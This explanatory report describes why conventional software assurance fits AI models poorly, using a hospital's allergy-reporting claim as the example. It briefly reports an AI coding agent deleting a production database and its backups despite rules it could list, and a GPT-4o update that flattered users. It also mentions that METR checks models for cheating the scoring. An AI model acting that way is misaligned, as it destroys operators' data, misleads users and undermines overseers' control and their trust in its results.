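# Technical Obstacles to Assuring Modern AI Models

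## What assurance requires, and how AI models differ from ordinary software

Assurance means giving evidence and arguments that justify confidence in a stated claim about a system. Engineers do this for aircraft controls, railway signalling, nuclear reactors and medical devices, where a failure can kill people and regulators want this justification before the system goes into service. For software, they have settled over several decades on a method of writing down what the program must do, then checking piece by piece that it does it. AI models fit this method badly because developers do not write down a model's behaviour, which instead results from training on data.

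Suppose a hospital wants a language model to draft its discharge summaries, the letters that tell a patient's own doctor what happened during a stay. The model is hosted, so the supplier runs it and the hospital uses it over a network without ever holding a copy. If a draft leaves out a penicillin allergy and nobody notices, the next doctor may prescribe penicillin. The hospital must therefore show that no more than 1 in 10,000 summaries omits a drug allergy in the patient's record.

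### Claim, argument and evidence

*Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future* (Stroud, 2026) uses the definition of assurance in the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, which is "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". According to a note in the standard, assurance is always about a claim. This means that people can assure only something specific about a model, such as the hospital's figure for allergies, and not the model as a whole.

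An assurance case is a structured document that links a claim to its evidence by explicit argument. When the claim is about safety, engineers call it a safety case. Stroud gives the example of a claim that a car is roadworthy, supported by a certificate, dated 14 April 2026, from the yearly British inspection. The car passed, with advisories for a nail in one tyre and a cracked rear lamp. To link the certificate to the claim, the argument must show that the inspection covers the faults that make cars dangerous, and that a pass in April is still evidence of roadworthiness in December, despite the nail.

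The standard also distinguishes a valid argument, whose conclusion follows if its premises are true, from a sound one, which is valid and has true premises. With AI models, much of the difficulty is in showing that the premises are true. An assurance case can easily include premises such as "the test patients resemble our patients" and "the model we tested is the model now running", but these are hard to establish.

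Safety cases spread in Britain as lawmakers moved from setting detailed rules to setting goals. According to Stroud, the old rules could not keep up with new technology, and the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 left it to operators to show how they had made an activity safe. After the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, offshore operators had to submit a safety case showing that they had identified the major hazards and reduced the risks as far as was reasonably practicable.

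Such a case draws on both verification, which checks that a system meets its written requirements, and validation, which checks that the system and its requirements serve the real need. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from the British defence ministry's laboratory, phrases these as "did we build the thing right?" and "did we build the right thing?" Suppose the hospital's requirement mentions only the allergy field of the patient record, but nurses also type allergies into their free-text notes. A system that copies the field faithfully passes verification but fails validation, because it misses allergies recorded only in the notes.

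### How engineers assure conventional software

The process starts from hazards, meaning circumstances with an unacceptably high risk of leading to harm. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe the usual sequence. Engineers look for hazards and change the design to remove them or soften their effects. They write requirements for what the system must bring about in its surroundings, then specifications for how it will do so, and then the code. Three verification tasks follow:

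- Intent: the specifications are correct and complete with respect to the requirements.
- Correctness: the code is correct and complete with respect to the specifications.
- Innocuity: any part of the code that derives from no requirement has no unacceptable effect. A team may need only the trigonometric functions of a software library, for instance, and install all of it.

Aviation has the strictest version of this. Its software standard, DO-178C, sets five levels of rigour, from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, down to E. According to the summary in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026), developers at level A must trace every system requirement through two layers of software requirements to the source code and the tests, and trace every piece of code back to a requirement. Code that has no requirement behind it counts against the applicant for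 certification, even if it works perfectly.

All this evidence applies to one fixed version of the software. The companion standard for software tools, DO-330, lets a developer reuse a qualified tool without further work only if the version, the operating environment and the tool's requirements have all stayed the same. If the environment has changed, the developer has to show that the new one is equivalent. If the tool has changed, the developer has to analyze the change to determine how much of the old evidence is still valid.

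Bloomfield and Rushby explain why testing alone is not a practical way to assure critical software. A critical failure in an airliner may happen no more than about once in a billion hours. If a system has run for *n* hours without failing, and engineers know nothing else about it, the odds that it will run another *n* hours without failing are only about even. Supporting the airliner's figure by testing alone would therefore take about a billion hours, or 115,000 years. If the process above has already made engineers 95% confident that the software contains no dangerous faults, *n* hours without failure make another 10*n* likely. Combined with a staged introduction, in which each year of service supports the next, this makes the required testing feasible. The final claim therefore depends heavily on the requirements, traces and reviews. When engineers know less about the inside of a system,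 they need to test more or make a more modest claim.

Standards differ a good deal from one industry to the next. Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, in *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, boil them down to what they call the "4+1" principles:

1. Developers define safety requirements that address what the software contributes to the hazards of the whole system.
2. They preserve the intent of those requirements while breaking them down into more detailed ones.
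3. The software satisfies the requirements.
4. Developers identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour of the software, including behaviour that no requirement foresaw.
5. The "+1": the confidence they establish in the other four is in proportion to the software's contribution to risk.

The second principle is the least obvious, and Hawkins and colleagues illustrate it with a crash. In September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed in heavy rain at Warsaw. A sound high-level requirement prohibited deploying the spoilers and thrust reversers in the air. The detailed software requirements defined "on the ground" as a weight of over 12 tons on each main landing gear or, for the spoilers only, wheels turning faster than 72 knots. The aircraft touched down banked to one side, so only one gear carried weight, and the wheel on the wet runway slid instead of spinning up. The aircraft ran off the runway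 and two people died, even though the software met its specification and verification would have found nothing wrong.

Their example of the "+1" is the Sizewell B nuclear power station, which has a computerised protection system and a hard-wired one that fails in different ways. Engineers could therefore accept somewhat less evidence for the software than if it had been the only protection system.

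### How developers make and run a language model

A language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of different strengths. Each strength is a number called a weight, and a large model has billions of weights that together determine what it does with text. In pre-training, developers collect text from across the internet, filter it, and have the network predict the next word in billions or trillions of examples, while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. This stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

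The first conventional assumption, that somebody has a complete statement of what the system should do, fails here. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which Stroud's employer, the safety consultancy Adelard, wrote for Britain's nuclear regulator, points out that if anyone could specify the right output for every possible input, they could probably do the job without AI. In practice the training data serves as the specification, and it may not match what the designers had in mind. The hospital is worse off because its supplier gathered the data before the hospital had a requirement, so nothing in the data derives from the hospital's hazards. The hospital can state the allergy requirement fairly precisely, but not most of what makes a summary good or bad.

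Tracing and review also fail. A reviewer can read the ordinary code that runs the model, but the model's behaviour is in its weights, and no weight or group of weights corresponds to a requirement such as "include every allergy". Zietsman quotes a European aviation study that describes the link between requirements and implementation as "statistical rather than deterministic". Bloomfield and Rushby noted in 2024 that researchers had begun to match some concepts to clusters of artificial neurons, but judged that this still fell some way short of the understanding that assurance needs. Structural coverage, which measures how much of a program's internal structure the tests have exercised, also carries over poorly to AI models.

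The innocuity check is probably the hardest to apply to an AI model. A general-purpose model can write sonnets, debug code and argue about football. For the hospital, nearly all of that is the equivalent of code without a requirement, and nobody can remove it and leave only the part that summarises patient records.

After pre-training, developers fine-tune the model, training it further for the behaviour they want. They may show it worked examples, reward outputs that people prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback), or reward correct answers where a program can check them, as in mathematics. Developers also use fine-tuning to repair faults. In ordinary software, a programmer who corrects one function can usually confine the change and retest the parts around it. Adelard explains that a change to a model's weights affects its behaviour on every input and is likely to introduce new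 errors, so all the tests need repeating. For example, training the model to stop missing sulphonamide allergies might make it slightly worse at catching penicillin allergies.

The hospital only writes instructions in plain English, such as "list every drug allergy in the record", which its software sends to the model along with the patient's notes. These instructions are just more input to the model, even though they look like requirements or even lines of code. An instruction makes the wanted output more likely, sometimes much more likely, but doesn't guarantee it.

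When the model runs, the network computes a probability for every candidate for the next word, or fragment of a word. The surrounding software typically draws one at random, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Two runs of the same model on the same record can therefore give different summaries. Conventional testing relies on a program that passes a test today passing it again tomorrow, but one good summary of Mrs Smith's record does not show the hospital what the next run will produce. Adelard argues more generally that an AI component's failures are in principle systematic, like those of other software, but that it is more practical to treat them as random because nobody can pin down which inputs cause them. Treating failures as random suits a claim about their rate, such as 1 in 10,000, better than a claim that the system is free of faults.

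Few organisations use a bare model. Developers combine it with filters, connected databases and other software to form a system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system. Developers may also add tools, such as a web browser or access to files, and let the model plan and carry out a series of steps with little supervision, which makes it an agent. Engineers conventionally keep the critical parts of a system small and isolated from the rest, but an agent with broad access bypasses that isolation. Stroud cites an account by Jer Crane, founder of PocketOS, of how his AI coding agent deleted the production database and its backups in a single call in April 2026. When Crane's side asked for an explanation, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. This is one founder's account of one incident, but it fits the earlier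 point about instructions, since the agent had the rules as text and could still delete the database.

The last assumption that fails for AI models is that the version stays fixed. Suppliers keep improving their systems after release, often by further fine-tuning or by connecting them to newer data, and users of a hosted model cannot prevent these changes on their own.

Some conventional assurance methods still apply. Adelard expects AI developers to follow a defined process, strictly control every version of the data and model, and analyse the ordinary code around the model with the usual methods. Bloomfield and Rushby would also put as little trust as possible in the AI component, surrounding it with simpler "guards" that engineers can assure by conventional means. They contrast this with trying to make the AI component itself trustworthy, and see a spectrum between the two approaches.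 In the hospital, an ordinary program could compare the allergy field with each draft and hold back any draft that omits a listed allergy. This would work well for "penicillin" in a structured field but would do little for a nurse's note that the patient "came out in hives on amoxicillin last year", because recognising that as an allergy requires understanding language, and so most likely a second model. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the same problem with self-driving cars, whose guards often need AI to perceive the road.

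It is an open question how far better methods can close the gap. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) use the integrity of conventional safety-critical systems as their benchmark in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*. They propose causal models of the system and its environment as one way to check requirements more rigorously, but expect some uncertainty to remain regardless because both are so complex.

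### The obstacles, and the order in which an assurer meets them

Synoptix, a British systems-engineering consultancy, has put the difficulties into a short list. The firm works on submarines and fighter jets as well as AI, according to the WES profile *Synoptix*, from the Women's Engineering Society. Its list appeared in 2025 in techUK's *Why AI assurance will continue to fail*, a piece that the technology trade association published for the firm. It names these "technical gaps":

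- models and their capabilities change fast;
- even the simplest workable AI system is highly complex;
- models are "black boxes" whose inner mechanisms are hard to explain;
- conventional test procedures are not valid for them;
- models and data chains bring additional security weaknesses;
- key technical skills and investment are lacking.

This is a firm's opinion piece. The gaps take up a single parenthesis in it, and Synoptix asserts them without testing them or offering data. It also sells engineering advice of the kind it recommends. Adelard's report gives reasons for several of the same points, above all the opacity of models and the limits of testing, though these too are mostly engineering argument and not measurement. The final item on the list concerns people and money. The other five are technical obstacles, and how serious each one is depends on the claim. Someone who has to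 assure the hospital's system would meet them in roughly this order:

1. Fix the configuration the claim is about, meaning everything that determines behaviour: weights, instructions, settings, tools, connected data and serving software. Rapid change is the obstacle here.
2. Write requirements that say what counts as an omitted allergy and under which conditions the hospital will use the system, although nobody can specify the whole of its behaviour.
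3. Choose tests, since the usual ways of picking them for software do not carry over.
4. Judge whether those tests measure what matters on the wards.
5. Turn the results into a failure rate and compare it with 1 in 10,000.
6. Find out whether explanations of the model's inner workings add any evidence.
7. Check the security of the model, its data and its suppliers.
8. Assemble the assurance case, and decide whether it supports the hospital's claim, a weaker one, or none yet.

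## Fixing which system is being assured while models keep changing

Before the hospital can test its claim about allergies, it has to specify the whole configuration the claim covers. "The supplier's model" is too vague, because suppliers change their models and the software around them, sometimes without telling customers. When any part of the configuration changes, the hospital has to work out how much of the old evidence still holds, as an aviation developer does when a tool changes.

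Evidence can also go out of date even if the hospital's system doesn't change. An assessor may conclude that no AI model can do some dangerous thing, and a few months later a new model can. Tests also become less useful once the best models get nearly everything right.

### Suppliers change systems already in use

The best-known evidence of this is three years old and concerns models that few people would choose today. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, with the randomness of the output turned down low. Its scores moved a long way in three months, and not always downwards:

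| Task | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Count the "happy numbers" in a range | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Write code that runs exactly as given | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| Answer US medical licensing questions | 86.6% | 82.1% |
| Solve visual puzzles | 24.6% | 27.2% |
| Answer questions that take several look-ups | 1.2% | 37.8% |

This happened partly because the June version stopped following the instruction to think step by step. Its answers to the prime-number questions averaged about 4 characters, down from 638.

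Many people took the study as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that the results showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of capability. The first version of the study tested only prime numbers in its prime test. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", so both were equally bad at the task. The fall in working code came from extra text that the June version put around its programs, and nobody had checked whether the code itself was correct.

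Chen and colleagues added 500 composites in a revision that October. On this set, the March version recognised about 98% of the primes and 70% of the composites, much better than guessing. Most of the disagreement probably arose because the two sets of composites differed in difficulty. Narayanan and Kapoor had removed every number with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew from all composites in their range, more than half of which are even.

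It hardly matters to the hospital who is right. Suppose its software looks for the heading "Allergies" in each draft and copies the text below it into a box in the letter. If an updated model writes "Known sensitivities" instead, the box stays empty, even though the model is as good as ever at finding allergies. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept that an application can break when a model's behaviour changes, even if the model could still do the task with a different prompt. Vishal Misra, a Columbia University computer scientist who had built data interfaces on GPT, described in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* how you come to trust a behaviour and then it "changes without you knowing".

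A supplier can test an update and still miss a problem, as a later case shows. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery. Results from its standard tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and launched the update anyway.

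Even a model with fixed weights can get worse. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that degraded Anthropic's Claude models for some users that August and September. Anthropic's routing software sent some requests to servers meant for much longer documents. At first this affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, but a routine change to load balancing raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. A wrong setting on other servers put stray Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A compiler bug also made the software occasionally discard the most probable next word. Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A hospital that recorded only the model's version name would have had nothing in its records to show that anything had changed.

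### How quickly new models overtake old assessments

Some assurance arguments depend on what AI in general cannot do. For example, the hospital's security team might argue that no AI agent on the market could break into the records network unaided. This argument is no more reliable than the latest measurement of the best models' capabilities.

The most widely used measurement of this kind is the time horizon, which Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They collected 170 tasks and timed skilled people doing them. They then had AI agents attempt the same tasks and recorded how often each agent succeeded. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that it updates as it tests new models, describes the tasks as mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity,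 with results that a program can mark. For each model, METR fits a curve for the probability *p* of success on a task that takes people time *t*:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length *t* at which *p* is one half, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person two hours, and when it succeeds, it usually finishes several times faster than the person.

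In the 2025 paper's data, the horizon of the best models doubled about every 7 months from 2019 onwards. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) extended the suite to 228 tasks and found a doubling time of 131 days (4.3 months) for models since 2023 and 89 days (2.9 months) for models since 2024. The choice of tasks explains part of the faster doubling, since the old suite gave 165 and 109 days for the same periods. With the new tasks, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (November 2026) put the doubling time at four months.

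Even specialists have trouble keeping up. In January 2026, when the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March, METR had already estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only two and a half months after the previous record holder. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged her forecast much too conservative.

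Two reanalyses give reasons not to take the hours literally. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the results of 26 AIs and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

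The trend may also be slower on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations from benchmarks with data on staff use of AI at OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted.

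The hospital cannot read its failure rate off METR's chart, because it needs 99.99% success and METR publishes horizons for 50% and 80%. METR explains that even a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the results. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of little more than one hour. Extending the same curve to 99.99% gives a task length of about a hundredth of a second or less, which mainly shows that the curve should not be extended that far.

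Progress may be speeding up. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared internal data on training, computing power and the scores of unreleased models, as well as its forecasts, and let METR interview staff. According to the summary of the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, the acceleration was about 1.9-fold. METR thought that AI's help with the research probably accounted for most of the speed-up, but *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) noted that METR had no decisive evidence of the cause.

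Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that it had relied on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outside readers therefore have to rely partly on METR's judgement, though METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion.

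In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interpreted the report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold in its own safety policy, which requires progress at twice the earlier pace, plausibly because of AI. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted report. Four days later, Anthropic wrote in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and not on what it had observed.

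It is less clear that the acceleration extends to work like the hospital's. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the model's answers and reward correct ones. Discharge summaries are harder to check, so a new model could be much better at debugging without being any better at noticing an allergy in a nurse's note.

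### When a test becomes too easy

A test distinguishes between models only while they score somewhere in the middle. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* that a bad model and a terrible one both score 0%. Good and excellent models likewise both score 100%, at which point researchers call the benchmark saturated.

METR's suite came close to it in 2026. On 8 May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its page, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The suite then had only 31 tasks that took people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just 5 of them and estimated the rest. This explains why the 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

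With so few hard tasks, details of the analysis can change the results considerably. When METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake in March 2026, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. Leaving out publicly available tasks cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over 7. When an analyst at METR altered the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the altered results were strictly better. The horizon fell because the change made the fitted curve drop more steeply.

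METR published a larger suite in November and announced it in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America, some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, and others need judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These tasks give models more room to improve, but METR can no longer rely on a program to mark all the answers.

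Models have reached the top of other tests faster. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive reasoning puzzles, in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, a result that ARC Prize confirmed and Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb" (November 2026). That run used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, and the same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup. An assurer therefore has to record the whole configuration, because the model's name alone is not enough to predict its score.

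Another suite, which tests models on problems they must answer without writing out their reasoning, is becoming too easy. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no CoT time horizon*, GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of 37 benchmarks, while GPT-5.5 reached that score on 4. The testers added ten made-up benchmarks with longer tasks to get even a rough estimate of GPT-6 Astra's time horizon.

Running an evaluation is comparatively quick. METR chooses the software that connects the model to its tools, launches about 1,000 runs and checks whether the model cheated the scoring. The runs take a day in theory, but breakdowns and human review extend the whole process to at least one to two weeks. At a doubling time of 131 days, the best models' horizon grows by about 8% in two weeks, which is small compared with the other errors. Limited staff and the work of making harder tasks cause more of the delay.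 More than six months passed between METR's 16-hour notice and its new suite.

Saturation matters less to the hospital, because it wants a model that makes almost no mistakes and so hopes for high scores on allergy tests. But if every version passes the same 200 easy records, the hospital learns little about which version is safer. It also needs difficult cases, such as allergies that appear only in old letters or under a brand name, though difficult cases don't necessarily measure what matters on the wards.

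### Recording, pinning and retesting

The hospital can deal with most of this through configuration control, the ordinary engineering practice of recording exactly what a system consists of and managing every change to it. The record for the discharge system would include:

- the supplier's dated name for the model version, and the service through which the hospital reaches it;
- the full text of the instructions and every setting, including the one for randomness;
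- the fields and notes that the software sends to the model, and the version of any drug dictionary or other tool;
- the version of the program that checks each draft against the allergy field;
- the date of each test, with the results and the configuration that produced them.

The hospital cannot inspect a hosted model's weights or serving software, so it has to trust the supplier's version name and watch the system's behaviour.

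The next step is to pin the version, which means requesting the same dated version every time instead of whatever the supplier currently offers. Pinning would have protected the hospital from the 2023 change in GPT-4, because OpenAI offered both versions under separate names. But suppliers eventually withdraw old versions. Narayanan and Kapoor complained in 2023 that OpenAI maintained them for only a few months. When METR re-estimated its time horizons, it included only 14 of the 33 earlier models, partly because some were no longer publicly available. The hospital should therefore negotiate a notice period before a version is withdrawn, and an overlap in which it can run the old and new versions together, since without one it could be left with only an untested model or none at all.

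The hospital also needs a regression set, a fixed collection of cases that it reruns after every change to check whether anything has got worse. These would be records with known allergies, including awkward ones like the nurse's note about hives and amoxicillin. Because the output varies from run to run, the hospital should run each record several times. It should also compare versions record by record, not just on average. When METR moved its tests to new software, it similarly ran five unchanged models through the same tasks under both systems and found that two of them, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher under the old one.

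A regression set catches only the faults it covers, as OpenAI discovered when its tests missed a model's flattery. Clinicians should also read a sample of drafts without a checklist, and the hospital should add every real mistake to the set. To support its 1-in-10,000 claim statistically for a new version, the hospital needs to test far more records than a typical regression set contains.

The hospital should decide in advance which changes require new tests:

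| Change | How the hospital finds out | What it repeats |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier replaces the model version | Notice under the contract | All tests of the model's output |
| The supplier alters serving software under the same version name | A daily run of a few fixed records, and the number of drafts that the checking program holds back | The regression set, then the full tests if results have shifted |
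| Staff edit the instructions | The hospital's own change log | The regression set, with old and new instructions side by side |
| The records system gains a new allergy field or template | Notice from the IT department | The requirements review, and tests on records in the new format |
| A new ward or patient group starts using the system | A request from the ward | Tests on that group's records |

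The checking program is an especially easy way to detect changes. If it usually holds back two drafts a week and this week it holds back nine, something has probably changed, even if the supplier has announced nothing.

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, illustrate the difference such records make with an invented case of two hospitals that use the same diagnostic model. Both report 94% accuracy. One introduced the model through a randomised rollout, logs every time a doctor overrules it and monitors it for drift, while the other has only the accuracy figure. Srivastava and Sah argue that only the first hospital can defend its deployment decision with high confidence. They also make "temporal validity" a separate requirement for evidence, so an organisation has to renew its evidence over time. They leave it to each organisation to decide how much confidence is enough.

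### Agreeing changes in advance

Medical regulators have already had to reconcile fixed approvals with software that keeps improving. In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally has to go back to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A law of December 2022 allows the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. If the maker later makes a change that the plan covers, and follows the plan, it needs no new submission. The FDA issued its final guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. A plan has three parts:

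- The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the maker intends.
- The modification protocol sets out how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update, including the results that the new version must achieve.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

An example in the FDA's 2019 discussion paper, which preceded the law, shows which changes would need another FDA review. A device monitors intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when their condition becomes unstable. Its maker could retrain the software to give fewer false alarms without missing more real ones, if it had agreed that change with the FDA beforehand. Advertising that the device predicts instability before it starts would be a new use, so the FDA would need to review it again.

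The FDA may not regulate a tool that only drafts letters, but the hospital could write a similar plan for itself. The plan might let staff reword the instructions on tone and layout if the regression set shows no new omissions, and adopt a minor update from the supplier after a larger side-by-side test. Extending the system to children, or sending letters without a doctor's review, would always need a new assessment. Writing down the pass marks before anyone sees the results also makes it harder to excuse a bad result on the grounds that the new version is cheaper.

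But the hospital has less control than a device maker, which decides when to retrain its model and can hold back a version that fails. A hospital with a hosted model depends on what the supplier will agree to. The FDA's plans are also for specific changes that the maker can foresee and test. Switching to a new general-purpose model changes behaviour on every input, so the hospital should treat it as a new system, even if the version number barely changes.

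### How long evidence lasts

The time horizon gives a rough way to set an expiry date for evidence about the best available models. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/*d*) in *m* months. METR's original suite gave a doubling time of 109 days, or 3.6 months, for models since 2024, and later estimates fall on either side of that. At that pace, a six-month-old measurement of the frontier is too low by a factor of 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2. If the best model had a 12-hour horizon, the best model six months later would have a horizon of about 38 hours.

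The result depends heavily on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Growth in six months |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.8 times |
| 4.3 months | 2.6 times |
| 3.6 months | 3.2 times |
| 2.9 months | 4.2 times |

An assurer who can tolerate an error of a factor of two should replace such evidence after one doubling time, which is three or four months at the recent pace. Given the doubts about what the horizon measures, this trend is better used to prompt reassessment than to estimate how dangerous the newest models are.

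None of this arithmetic applies to the hospital's pinned model. If its weights stay the same, a competitor's better model does not make it more capable, and its rate of missed allergies should not change as long as the kind of record and the surrounding software stay the same. The hospital has no reason to discard good test results every four months just because newer models are more capable.

The conditions around the model do change. Doctors may read drafts less carefully after a year without a visible mistake, so more omissions reach patients even if the model makes no more of them than before. Doctors may also start prescribing a new drug whose name was not in the training data. The IT department may give the model a tool that searches old letters, which can cause new kinds of errors. Attackers can use newer models to look for weaknesses in the old one. A yearly expiry date might therefore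 suit the model's accuracy tests, if none of the listed changes happens sooner. But the security team's argument about what outside AI agents can do needs review every few months.

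## Writing requirements for a system too complex to specify in full

Once the hospital has pinned a configuration, it has to write down what that configuration must do. Everyone wants "a faithful summary", but two doctors can disagree about whether the same draft is faithful, and no program can settle the question. The allergy claim is much more precise but still ambiguous. "Recorded" might cover only the allergy field, or also a nurse's note and a scanned letter from 2009. It is also unclear whether a draft that mentions amoxicillin but not penicillin has left out an allergy.

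*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and Lawton, 2019) uses the term "semantic gap" for cases where the normal conditions for completely specifying a system's intended function are missing. Conventional projects have these gaps too, but programmers find many of them because they cannot write code for "recorded" without deciding what it means. People can train a model or type an instruction without deciding this, and the model will produce a letter whether or not they have.

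### Many models fit the same examples

Developers who train a model define the task mainly by examples, then check the result on other examples that they held back. The difficulty is that many different models can do equally well on both sets. D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when this happens. One of their illustrations is a simple model of an epidemic, in which the number of infected people at first grows as

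$$I(t) \approx I_0\, e^{(\beta - 1/D)\,t}$$

Here *I*₀ is the number infected at the start, *β* is the number of people each infected person infects per day, and *D* is how many days an infection lasts. Early case counts determine only the difference *β* − 1/*D*. If cases grow at a rate of 0.2 a day, *β* could be 0.3 with infections lasting 10 days, or 0.25 with infections lasting 20 days. Both versions fit the early data, but about 30% of the population is ill at the peak in the first and about 48% in the second. More early case counts would not show which version is right, but a doctor could find out by measuring how long patients stay infectious.

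D'Amour and colleagues then showed the same thing in real networks. They trained 50 image classifiers of one design on the same photographs and changed only the random seed, a number that determines details such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. The classifiers' scores were almost the same on the standard test but varied much more on pixelated or otherwise altered photographs. Models that detect eye disease differed on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. Models that predict kidney injury from patient records, the case closest to the hospital's, responded differently from one another when the researchers altered the time of day and the selection of blood tests in the records. Both reflect how a ward runs as well as how ill its patients are.

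Those models are old and small by today's standards, but the problem remains. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word predictions of language models trained with different seeds. The models grew more alike early in training, then diverged sharply, and only the larger ones slowly converged again. They agreed less on rare words than on common ones, so they may also agree less on drug names.

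Seeds also matter in fine-tuning. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model three times to reason in Greek, again changing only the seed. All three versions always reasoned in Greek, but the share of responses that lacked a final-answer line ranged from 3% to 41%. Overall, the seed made more difference than any change of data or method the researchers tried. Three runs are too few to estimate the spread well, but they show that it can be large.

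Two models can also give the same answer while relying on different parts of the input, as *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) points out. Suppose two versions of the hospital's model both list penicillin allergies correctly in every test. One uses the nurse's note. The other infers the allergy when a patient is given an unusual antibiotic, because such patients are often allergic to the usual one. The second version will miss the allergy of a patient who came in with a broken wrist and needed no antibiotic.

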